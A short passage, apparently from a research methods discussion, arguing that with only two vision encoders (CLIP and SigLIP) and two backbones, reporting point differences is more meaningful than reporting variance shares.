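The results would apply to the two encoders and two backbones in the experiment. Two encoders can't represent the full range available, and a variance share calculated from them would depend on which two were chosen as much as the shares from Yang and colleagues' grid depend on whether DINOv2 is included. Differences in points are more useful to report, because adding another encoder would not change the measured gap between CLIP and SigLIP.
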